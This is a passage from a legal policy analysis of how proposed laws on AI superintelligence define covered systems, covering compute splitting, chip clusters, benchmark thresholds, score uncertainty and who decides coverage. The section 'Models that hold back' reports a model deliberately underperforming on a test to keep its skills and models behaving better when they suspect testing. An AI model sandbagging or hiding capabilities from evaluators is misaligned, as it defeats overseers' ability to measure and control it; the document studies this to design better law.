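When the split is among companies, the treatment of affiliates also matters. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is "large", but has no equivalent rule for their training compute. S. 2938 has no affiliate rule at all. It treats anyone who "owns" an advanced system as a developer, but each of the four models would still be below the threshold even if one parent company owned them all.

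The UK bill deals with this better because clause 7 punishes work designed to facilitate superintelligence, even if someone else finishes the work. Its reporting rule for suppliers is easier to evade. Under clause 12, a designated supplier must regularly report the share of its capacity that goes to any customer above a set proportion. If the proportion were 10%, four affiliates could each take 8%. None would appear in the report, although together they had almost a third of the supplier's capacity. The Home Secretary could still find them by asking for the full customer register.

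Dividing the work among countries may also help a company escape the law. Clause 38 applies to activities if a "substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the UK. A company that spread its training evenly across 20 countries, including the UK, would do 5% of the computing there. A prosecutor could rely on the organisational steps instead if the company's managers ran everything from London, but the clause might not apply if they ran it from Geneva.

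### Lawful models joined together

Teams of AI agents can do better than their members. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a team of its models, with Claude Opus 4 in charge and copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers, beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks. Some of that gain came from using more computing power rather than from teamwork, but the source of the gain is irrelevant under a definition based on capability. On tasks where each step depends on the last, however, agents can hinder each other.

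The models can have different owners. Suppose a user rents a planning model from one company and a coding model from another, downloads a free model that is good at persuasion, and connects them with orchestration software that a volunteer wrote. Together the models meet clause 3 of the UK bill, though none of them does alone. The bill doesn't make it obvious who developed this superintelligence, or when.

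The user is the person most likely to have broken the law, on the day the models first ran together. The volunteer may have facilitated the work, and would be guilty if they intended to do so or recklessly disregarded the risk. The model companies probably knew nothing about it. But under a definition that covers systems somebody can "easily" modify, they might have been liable from the day they released their models, because connecting a model to free software takes very little effort.

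The user's conviction could also hurt the companies. Clause 17 requires the court to order the forfeiture of any "development or deployment artefact" relevant to the offence, including model weights and copies of them. The court must then order their destruction unless somebody needs them as evidence. The clause isn't limited to the defendant's property, so on a literal reading, a judge might have to order the destruction of a commercial model that millions of people use lawfully.

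A drafter could deal with joined systems like this:

> (1) Two or more models form a combined system if they exchange outputs to pursue a common task without a person reviewing each exchange.
>
> (2) A person develops a combined system by connecting its models so that together they have a listed capability that none of them has alone.
>
> (3) A person who only supplies a model or software does not develop the combined system unless that person knows that somebody intends to use it for that purpose.

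Subsection (1) covers many harmless products, including a travel website that passes a customer's request from a translation model to a booking model. Subsection (2) protects these products because the combination has no listed capability. Subsection (3) leaves a gap for suppliers who choose not to ask what their customers are doing. A licensing law could narrow that gap by requiring suppliers to investigate obvious warning signs, such as thousands of accounts working on one task.

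Proof would still be difficult. The user could run the combined system on rented servers for an afternoon and then delete the software. Each model company would have a log of only its own model's messages, so an investigator would have to obtain all the logs and match them up.

### The rule for chip clusters

Chips are easier to find than software, so a law can use a group of them as its unit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that governments keep every "covered chip cluster" in a monitored facility. This is the draft treaty from MIRI. A covered cluster has more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

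- they are physically in the same place;
- the bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s);
- they "are networked to perform workloads together".

Scher and colleagues chose these figures so that the rules would not affect ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few internet connections outside data centres reach 25 Gbit/s. Sixteen H100s would also need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the treaty's limit for a training run.

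Suppose a company has three sites, hundreds of miles apart, each with a single server equal to 15 H100s. One 10 Gbit/s link joins the first site to the second, and another joins the second to the third. No site is big enough to count alone. Together they equal 45 H100s, but because they are in different places and their links total only 20 Gbit/s, they form a covered cluster only under the third condition, if they work on the same job. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 45 chips could reach 10^24 operations in about 260 days, though the slow links would lengthen that.

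Small changes to the arrangement affect the result:

| Arrangement | Same place? | Over 25 Gbit/s? | Networked to work together? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sites, two links, one training run | No | No (20) | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with a third link between the first and third sites | No | Yes (30) | Yes | Yes |
| Three sites, two links, unrelated work | No | No (20) | No | No |
| Three sites, no links, staff carry the model between them on drives | No | No | Arguably not | Probably not |
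| 17 tenants in one building, each with one H100 | Yes | Perhaps | No | Yes |

An inspector can check the first two conditions with a map and a network diagram. The third depends on what the chips are doing, and nobody is monitoring these sites yet, so the company could say that the links carry backups. Sales records may be better evidence. The treaty would require governments to make reasonable efforts to track chip sales, and the records would show one buyer acquiring the equivalent of 45 H100s.

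The definition also has a drafting fault. It covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, but the three conditions define only "networked cluster". Read literally, "any set" would include 17 chips owned by 17 strangers in different cities. Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend this, because their commentary describes clusters as sets of interconnected chips. Deleting "set of AI chips or" would fix the fault.

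The treaty text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that 16 chips is twice the number the book treats as clearly safe. With a limit of eight, each of the three sites would be a covered cluster by itself, and a company that wanted 45 chips would need at least six sites to avoid the rule. But governments would have to find much smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues expect finding them to become quite difficult below about 100 chips.

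### Punishing deliberate splitting

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so somebody with $36,000 might try to avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of four days. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes this a crime if the person does it "for the purpose of evading" the report. An AI law could likewise forbid anyone to divide a training run for the purpose of evading a compute threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, an email telling engineers to keep each part below it would be strong evidence of that purpose.

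The financial rule proved too broad in practice. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that investigators had used the law mainly against people and businesses with lawful incomes. The money came from lawful sources in 91% of the 278 sampled cases where its source was clear, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. TIGTA noted that the government had seized money without filing criminal complaints, and that many owners gave up trying to prove their innocence. The IRS stopped most seizures of this kind in October 2014.

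A purpose test applies to people who deliberately avoided a rule, whether or not they did anything the rule was meant to prevent. A university that split the training of a weather model to stay out of the S. 2938 programme would have deliberately evaded it without endangering anyone. A purpose test could also apply to a company that trained a smaller model to avoid regulation, which a threshold is supposed to allow. The offence should therefore require that the parts contribute to one model or combined system above the threshold.

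The proposal in the Sanders-Casar summary goes further than the financial rule. It would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. The summary doesn't define "circumvent". If a company deliberately limited its model to a few domains to keep it from matching people across "a broad range", a prosecutor could call that circumvention, even though the company had complied with the ban. The Act should limit the word to producing a banned system by indirect means.

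Banking rules also contain a better model for most AI laws. A bank must add together cash transactions in one business day if it knows that they are for the same person, whatever that person's reasons. An AI agency could similarly add up related training runs without proving why the company had divided them, and consider the company's purpose only at sentencing. The Sanders-Casar bill might give the agency the information it needs. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans to the new AI department before development, and a plan for the whole project would show all four runs.

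### Affiliates and people acting together

Many laws treat companies under common control as one company. Under such a rule, a parent could not escape the definition by giving each of four subsidiaries one run of the four-part project. But a law that added up all of a group's training operations would also catch a conglomerate whose car company and drug company had each used 6 × 10^25 operations on unrelated models. The drafter should add affiliates' operations together only when their models contribute to the same product.

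Common control also depends on a percentage. If the law set it at more than half the shares, four founders could escape the definition by each owning one of the companies and cooperating by agreement.

Under UK takeover law, investors who cooperate to gain control of a company under an agreement or understanding, even an informal one, are "acting in concert", and the Takeover Code counts their shares together. The same approach would cover the four founders, but without some limit it would be much too broad for AI research, because researchers cooperate informally all the time. For example, two hundred volunteers who improve an open-source training library arguably have an understanding, and one of them may work for a company that uses the library to train a very large model.

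A narrower clause would apply only to people who agree to produce or operate a particular model or combined system. It would cover the founders but not the volunteers or a cloud company that rents chips to all four founders without knowing their plans. An enforcer might struggle to prove the agreement, particularly if the founders never wrote it down.

### Models that pass from hand to hand

A model can also change gradually as it passes through several companies. The European Commission's guidance treats further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's life, so a provider can't escape the definition by hiring a contractor. For independent companies, the guidance instead applies the one-third rule for modifications.

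That rule measures each company's contribution separately. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and five companies improve it in turn, each adding 9 × 10^24. Each contribution is 30% of the original training, so none of the five takes on a provider's duties, even though together they have added one and a half times the original amount.

Scher and colleagues' treaty sets a fixed limit of 10^23 operations per "post-training run" for modifying existing models. A developer could do ten runs of 9 × 10^22 operations without exceeding it. Inspectors would probably notice the split, because they would have to approve each run in advance, but the treaty could rule it out by applying the limit to the combined total.

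A national law could require a model to come with a running total of the operations used to modify it. Anyone who modified the model would add their own operations to the total, and would need approval first if this took it past, say, 5% of the original training. If successive companies each added 0.4%, the thirteenth would have to apply. It would have added no more than each of the others, but it could tell from the total that it needed approval. The method works best for models that companies license to one another. With an openly downloadable model, anyone can train a copy in private and pass it on with the old total.

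## Writing test results into the definition

A count of operations measures what went into a model, not what the model can do. To find that out, somebody has to test it, and the drafter has to decide what legal effect the result will have. There are three main options:

- The statute can name a benchmark, meaning a standard set of questions or tasks, and a score that decides whether a system is covered.
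- It can adopt a test that an outside body maintains, such as an international standard.
- It can let test results count as evidence, and leave a court or agency to decide whether the system meets a definition written in ordinary words.

### The evidence rule in clause 13

The UK bill treats test results as evidence. Clause 13 of ControlAI's May draft would let the Home Secretary prescribe evaluation methods, thresholds or indicators that count as evidence, "but not conclusive evidence", of a material improvement in a precursor skill. A court would still have to decide whether a relevant expert would consider the improvement meaningful.

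Suppose the regulations treat a 10-point rise on a hacking test as evidence of a material improvement, and a company's new model gains 12 points. The company can call an expert to testify that the old model gave correct answers but lost marks for bad formatting. A gain of 8 points could still count as a material improvement if experts think it matters.

The expert must judge on evidence "reasonably available at the relevant time". This protects a developer from being judged on techniques discovered later, unlike the "easily modified" wording in the American texts.

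Clause 13 doesn't specify how much weight a prescribed threshold carries, so a jury could give it very little. But a company that disputes a score should do so when the court is deciding materiality. A finding against the company on that issue triggers the presumption of risk in clause 8(2), which the company may not be able to rebut.

Clause 8 also requires the court to consider any failure to act on test results. A cynical company might respond by testing less, so that it has fewer results to act on. Clause 13 lists things the precaution rules must cover, including the filtering of training data, but it doesn't expressly mention testing for the precursor skills. The drafter should add this testing to the list.

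### Fixed and moving references

Incorporation by reference makes an outside document part of the law by naming it. A static reference adopts one version, while a dynamic reference also adopts later versions. The U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 uses a dynamic reference to define "foreign adversary". The definition relies on a federal regulation "or successor regulations", so its meaning changes if officials rewrite the regulation.

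That is fairly uncontroversial because the officials work for the government. A dynamic reference to a private benchmark would let its makers change the law by replacing some questions. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a scheme in which a private company did much of the work, because a federal agency kept the final decision. Congress could therefore probably let an agency adopt each new version of a benchmark after reviewing it, but automatic adoption would be much riskier. When federal agencies incorporate a standard into their regulations, Federal Register rules limit them to the approved edition.

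In the UK, Parliament can authorise almost any arrangement, but courts presume that a minister can't pass a delegated power to someone else. Clause 13 doesn't mention outside tests "as updated from time to time". If the Home Secretary wants the regulations to follow updates to such a test automatically, the bill should include those words.

A static reference avoids the problem of private lawmaking but soon goes out of date. In April 2026, a US appeals court considered ten standards for construction steel and aluminium that building codes had incorporated. Their publisher, ASTM International, had since updated nine of them, according to LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026). An old steel standard may still produce a sound building, but an old AI benchmark is less useful because developers have had years to train on its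 questions.

### Public law and secret questions

People should be able to read the law that binds them, but when a law incorporates a standard, the body that wrote the standard often owns the copyright and sells copies. American courts have been ruling in favor of public access. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that it was fair use for a non-profit group to post incorporated standards online (Hersh, 2023, *Copyright case*). In April 2026, *ASTM v. UpCodes* extended that reasoning to a company that publishes building codes for profit.

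The *UpCodes* ruling is only preliminary, and the court left open how much ASTM would lose. Gesmer and Updegrove (2026), in *IBR and Fair Use*, support the Pro Codes Act, a bill in Congress that would let standards bodies keep their copyright if they post incorporated standards online for free. They warn that the bill doesn't remove the fair-use defence, so someone sued for copying the standards could still win.

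In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024) that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing toy-safety standards that formed part of EU law. The European Commission (2025) says it responded to a later request for standards by directing the applicant to a website that requires an EU Login account. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, have challenged the Commission's approach to such requests in *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). No judgment appears to have followed by early December 2026.

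The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in April 2026. In *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), a case about ISO methods for measuring cigarette smoke, it ruled that access to the methods must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and that the EU must pay for it. CEN and CENELEC (2026), the European standards bodies, stress that the judgment does not affect copyright protection.

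A law that incorporates an AI benchmark's questions may have to publish them, which can make the test useless. Public questions can end up in training data, and a model may then score well because it has memorised the answers. A steel standard can be freely available without this problem, because reading the test doesn't help a manufacturer's beam pass it.

Under clause 25 of the UK bill, an inspector can forbid a company to keep the design, content or detailed results of an evaluation, and the Home Secretary may disclose only "high-level or aggregated conclusions". This protects the test questions, but a defendant facing life imprisonment would want to know which tasks the model attempted and how the inspectors marked them. Without those details, the defence could hardly challenge the score, and a judge might refuse to admit it. The bill should let the court order disclosure to the defence's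 experts under a duty of confidence.

An AI law that uses a test in its definition could publish the skills assessed, the marking rules, sample tasks and the pass mark, withholding only the live questions until they are retired. Learner drivers similarly know which skills the examiner will assess but not which junctions they will meet.

### How Humanity's Last Exam aged

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) released *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 3,000 expert-written questions, because models already scored over 90% on popular benchmarks. In early 2025 the best model scored 8% on it, and Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* reported scores below 10% for the models of the time. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

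A legislator in early 2025 might well have set the legal line at 50%, more than six times the best score at the time. By November 2026, every model with a score in Anthropic's comparison had passed that line, including Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 67.7% and which Anthropic recommends for everyday office work and coding. A ban based on that line would have outlawed an ordinary commercial product in under two years.

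The exam also measures only some of the abilities relevant to a ban on superintelligence. It tests expert academic knowledge and reasoning, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system could run a company or evade its operators.

The questions in Humanity's Last Exam also changed. Scale AI describes a later version with 2,500 questions, after reviewers removed those that a web search could easily answer and replaced some of them. The makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000, called HLE-Diamond. If a statute named only "Humanity's Last Exam", a court would have to decide which set it meant. If it meant whichever set was current, the makers could change a model's legal status by dropping easy questions. Scale AI, one of the makers, has sold services to AI developers, so the change might also affect its customers.

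Regulations can keep up better than a statute can. Under clause 13, the Home Secretary would have to review the assessment behind the precaution rules at least every six months. A British threshold could have changed three times between January 2025 and November 2026 if someone had been following developments.

### A score of 78%

In a hypothetical example, a law covers any system that can complete at least 80% of a certain kind of task. An agency tests a model on 500 such tasks, and the model completes 390, or 78%. The model seems to fall just outside the law.

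But another 500 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score. The usual 95% interval for the model's true success rate is

0.78 ± 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500) = 0.78 ± 0.036

or roughly 74% to 82%. The legal line is inside that range. Even a model with a true success rate of exactly 80% would score 78% or less about one time in seven.

The law therefore has to specify who bears the doubt. If it requires a party to prove its case with this 95% interval, the score that settles the question depends on which party that is:

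| Rule | Score that settles it | Result at 78% |
|---|---|---|
| The raw score decides | 80% (400 tasks) | Not covered |
| The enforcer must show the rate is at least 80% | 83.4% or more (417 tasks) | Not covered |
| The developer must show the rate is below 80% | 76.2% or less (381 tasks) | Covered |

In a criminal trial, doubt has to favour the defendant, so the ban is weaker than its wording suggests. A model with a true success rate of 82% would fall outside it more than three times out of four. A legislature that wants to ban systems that reach 80% should set the criminal threshold below 80%.

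Under a licensing law, uncertainty in a test result should count against the developer. The developer has the model and can pay for more testing, and if it loses, it has to apply for a licence rather than go to prison. A test of about 1,650 tasks would reduce the margin of error to two percentage points, so a developer with a borderline result could often resolve the uncertainty by running a longer test.

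The wording of the definition can remove some of this doubt. If the law covers any system that "scores 80% on the 500 tasks in the Schedule", those tasks are the whole test rather than a sample. For the model that scored 78%, the only remaining question is whether it would get the same score on another run. A developer can apply this definition more easily, but it can also train a system specifically for those 500 tasks.

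### Different scores from one model

The interval accounts for luck in the choice of tasks but not for how the tester sets up the model, which can matter more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other tools, according to the evaluation notes in *Humanity's Last Exam*. A legal threshold of 60% would therefore cover this model only if it was tested with tools.

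Test scores also depend on how much time and computing power a model is given. Many models have an "effort" setting that controls how much work they do on each problem, and Anthropic generally reports scores at the highest setting. A company that wanted to stay below a legal threshold could report scores at the lowest setting. It could also test with a plain prompt even if its engineers had found a much better one.

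Testers also have to deal with leaked answers. For the run with tools, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts for answers copied from such sources, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Each precaution is sensible but involves a judgement that could move a borderline score across a legal threshold.

Safeguards can even change which model is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. On one test of scientific research, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, so a ban on models scoring 75% or more would apply only to Mythos. In most Claude applications, Fable's safeguards pass suspicious cybersecurity queries to an older model, Opus 4.8, so an inspector who tested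 Fable's hacking skills through the public product would partly be testing Opus.

Whether to test a model with its safeguards on depends on the operative clause. If the clause regulates sales, it is reasonable to test the version customers will get. If it bans development, the inspector should test the model without safeguards, because the company has already built the capability and someone who stole the model could remove the safeguards.

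### Cigarettes and diesel cars

A product can pass a legal test while doing what the law was meant to prevent. EU law limits a cigarette's smoke to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide, measured by ISO methods. The testing machine leaves open the tiny holes in the filter, which let in air that dilutes the smoke. Smokers cover these holes with their fingers and lips. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), written by campaigners against the industry, puts real emissions at two to three times the measured level on average.

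A Dutch foundation asked the authorities to enforce the limits, and a Rotterdam court agreed that the ISO method didn't properly reflect how people smoke. But in April 2026 the Court of Justice held that the foundation couldn't rely on a different method, because it had had access to the standards. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026) points out that any change has to come from the EU's institutions.

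If an AI law made a named benchmark decisive in the same way, an outside researcher could show that a model had a forbidden ability, but the finding would have no legal effect. Clause 13 of the UK bill avoids this by letting prosecutors rely on other evidence when the prescribed test misses something.

Volkswagen's cheating was more deliberate. Between about 2009 and 2015, it sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position. The pollution controls worked fully during the test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment.

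Volkswagen's cars had passed the emissions test but still broke US rules, which separately banned "defeat devices". These are, broadly, components that make emission controls less effective in normal driving without a permitted reason. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, and the EU began requiring emissions tests on the road that year. An AI law needs both a ban on rigging the test and a way to check how the system performs in ordinary use.

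### Models that hold back

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. In experiments published in December 2024 by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. A legal threshold based on test results creates the same kind of incentive if a model has any reason to avoid the consequences of crossing it.

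Models can also notice that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute investigated a July 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Its October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone can't show whether the newer models are safer or just behave better when they suspect a test.

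S. 2938 defines "scheming behavior" to include a system hiding its true capabilities from its designers or operators, and testers would collect data on how likely that is. They would also have to use attacks at least as strong as the jailbreaks expected in the real world, which may reveal abilities that ordinary prompts don't.

A drafter could deal with both kinds of gaming like this:

> (1) A developer must submit for testing the most capable version of the system in its possession, with the tools, prompts and settings that give the best results known to the developer.
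>
> (2) A developer must not train, instruct or configure a system to perform worse when it is, or appears to be, under test.
>
> (3) Where there is substantial evidence that a system recognised a test or withheld effort, its score may be used to show that it has a capability but not that it lacks one.

Subsection (2) is equivalent to the ban on defeat devices. It doesn't punish a developer whose model learned to underperform on its own, but subsection (3) stops that developer from benefiting from the low score. A high score is still good evidence, because a model can't easily fake an ability it doesn't have, provided the answers haven't leaked.

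Subsection (3) gives developers a reason to hide evidence. If a model often remarks that a task looks like a test, its developer can't use a low score to get a licence. The easiest solution is to train the model to stop making the remark, which wouldn't change whether the model can detect tests. Subsection (2) wouldn't clearly forbid this, so the law should also require developers to disclose any training that affects whether a model mentions being tested.

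## Leaving the decision to an agency, a court or an expert panel

Even when a test is well designed, somebody has to decide whether its result brings a system within the law. A legislature can try to settle this in advance with a detailed definition, or it can write a loose definition and name who will decide. For example, a statute might ban any AI system that "poses an extreme risk of escaping human control" and leave a minister, an agency, a panel of experts or a court to decide which systems do. This is a form of delegation, in which a legislature gives another body the power to fill in or change a rule.

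An agency, court or expert panel can examine an actual system using current evidence, which legislators could not do when they drafted the statute. But developers can no longer tell from the statute alone whether their system meets the definition. The drafter therefore has to take as much care over the standard and procedure for making the decision as over the definition itself.

### Ministers and agencies

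An agency can act quickly without a definition of superintelligence. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) identifies them as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and says Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

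Commerce could act quickly partly because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. The exemption also leaves a company that thinks Commerce has misjudged its model with few ways to contest the decision.

Several bills would replace this improvised power with one designed for the purpose. Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that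 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September, he had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas he had heard. Under the Act, an advanced model would need approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before release, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the administration's current approach, but they give no criteria for granting approval.

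The test for approval could matter more than the definition of an advanced model, and the words "approval required" don't specify it. If a developer has to show that its model can't escape human control, the regulator may never approve anything, because nobody knows how to prove that. But the regulator may refuse almost nothing if it has to approve a model unless there is strong evidence of danger.

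Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on outside verifiers. Because it sets no binding federal safety standards, the regulator would have to decide case by case which models are dangerous enough to block.

Earlier versions of the bill set the standard differently. Under a June draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, CAISI would have decided what risk was acceptable, with advice from the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. According to FAI, a US think tank, the July version had licensed verifiers judge whether a developer's own safety framework was adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that this version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification. The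 bill therefore defined precisely which models to examine but only loosely which were acceptable.

The UK bill gives most of the decisions to the Home Secretary, who can extend the law by regulation. Some regulations would need a vote in both Houses of Parliament. Others would become law unless one House annulled them, usually within 40 days. ControlAI's May draft distributes the two procedures in a strange way:

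| What the Home Secretary can do | Parliament's role | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a precursor resource | May annul | Suppliers' duty to keep records |
| Add a precursor skill | Must approve | An offence carrying up to life imprisonment |
| Add an accelerant, such as automated AI research | Must approve, if a court corrects the cross-reference | An offence carrying up to life imprisonment |
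| Prescribe precautions for developers | May annul | An offence carrying a fine |
| Remove a supplier from the register | Must approve | That supplier's duty to keep records |

The Home Secretary could prescribe precautions for every AI developer in the country without a vote in Parliament, but would need one to remove a single chip supplier from a list. Read literally, the faulty cross-reference in clause 6 also means that the approval requirement applies to nothing, so a minister could create a crime punishable by life imprisonment without a vote in either House.

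### Expert panels

Ministers rarely know much about machine learning, so drafters often add an expert panel. Sanders and Casar propose an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board, which would give a new federal agency "independent scientific and technical advice". Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the agency would be a Cabinet-level department that would police the industry. The department would make the decisions, and the sponsors' summary includes no requirement for it to follow the board's advice, publish that advice or explain why it disagrees.

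Such advice can have little influence, as British drug policy shows. The Home Secretary must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before changing a drug's legal class, but doesn't have to follow its recommendations. In January 2009, the government moved cannabis into a stricter class against the council's advice. Later that year, Home Secretary Alan Johnson dismissed the council's chair, David Nutt, for criticising government policy in public.

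A panel can also make the decision itself. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 that if OpenAI declared it had reached artificial general intelligence, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

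The arrangement suited a contract better than it would suit a ban. OpenAI gained from a "yes" and Microsoft from a "no", so each had a reason to give the panel evidence that the other would rather leave out. Under a ban, the developer would want a "no" and might be the only party with good evidence. The panel also had no role until OpenAI made a declaration, and a company that had built something illegal would have little reason to declare it. A statutory panel would need the power to open an inquiry without a declaration from the developer.

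In April 2026, the two companies revised the deal so that OpenAI's payments would run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress. Both had skilled lawyers and strong reasons to define AGI carefully, but they chose a fixed date instead. The panel appears never to have ruled on anything.

US constitutional law makes a binding panel harder to create than an advisory one. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges had more power than their method of appointment allowed, because no senior official could review their decisions. If nobody could overrule an expert panel on AI, the president would probably have to nominate its members and the Senate confirm them. Congress could avoid this by letting a Senate-confirmed official reverse the panel's findings, but that official would then have the final say.

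The statute also needs a voting rule. Suppose a panel has five members, each of whom recognises a superintelligence 70% of the time and mistakes an ordinary system for one 30% of the time. If they err independently, the number of votes required has a large effect:

| Votes needed to ban a system | Chance of catching a superintelligence | Chance of banning an ordinary system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 97% | 47% |
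| 3 of 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.2% |

Real experts would have read the same test reports and would tend to make the same mistakes, so adding members would help less than it does in these figures. But a drafter who writes only "if the Panel so determines" hasn't set the number of votes required, and depending on that number, the panel could catch almost every superintelligence or miss most of them. It might make sense to require few votes for a temporary halt and more for a permanent ban.

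### Courts

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would leave the decision to a court. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The June draft of FRONTIER also relied on the courts, but a state or federal attorney general could go to court only after a licensed verifier found a product too dangerous to release.

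Leaving the decision to judges has advantages. They don't answer to the president, they hear both sides, and they usually give public reasons that a higher court can check. A federal judge can also act within hours by issuing a temporary restraining order, without hearing from the other side if necessary. The order normally lasts up to 14 days.

The problem with Anthropic's draft is the word "imminent". Suppose inspectors find that a model in a sealed laboratory could take over a power grid, and its developer plans to release it in eight months. The catastrophe would be enormous, but the developer could argue that it isn't imminent, since nothing can happen before the release and the company may fix the problem by then. The government might have to wait seven months before acting. If the model escaped in the meantime, the government wouldn't have evidence that the catastrophe was imminent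 until it was already happening.

The standard is even less suitable for a ban on development, because a half-trained model may pose no imminent risk until the training run that makes it dangerous. A court could still make the decision if the statute replaced "imminent" with something the court could assess earlier, such as a substantial risk that continuing the training would produce a listed capability.

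A court also has to wait for a case. It has no staff to run evaluations and relies on the evidence the parties present. If the government has never tested a model, anyone who asks a judge to stop that model is unlikely to succeed. A court therefore works best as a check on an agency that has already investigated.

### The legislature

Under S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, the Energy Secretary may propose, by rule, a new definition of "advanced artificial intelligence system" to replace the threshold of 10^26 operations. The new definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Like an ordinary bill, the resolution must pass both Houses and go to the president for signature.

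The provision also doesn't let the Secretary propose a new definition of superintelligence, and it gives no standard for the definition that the Secretary can propose. The bill requires annual reports to Congress, which might prompt a change, but it doesn't set a deadline for a vote or prevent a Senate filibuster.

Recent experience suggests that Congress might take a long time to act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

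Training methods would keep improving while Congress considered a new threshold. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved each year, a threshold that took 18 months to approve would be almost three times too high by the time it passed.

However, the requirement for a vote means that a Secretary who considered AI regulation a nuisance couldn't alone raise the threshold to 10^28 and release every developer from the programme.

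Congress has used a faster procedure before. In 1990, it set up a commission to choose military bases for closure, because members were unwilling to vote to close bases in the areas they represented. If the president approved the commission's list, it took effect unless Congress passed a joint resolution rejecting the whole list within 45 days. An AI law could treat new definitions the same way. To keep the protection against a hostile Secretary, it could use the fast procedure only for definitions that widen the law's scope and keep the slow one for those that narrow it.

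### How much Congress can delegate

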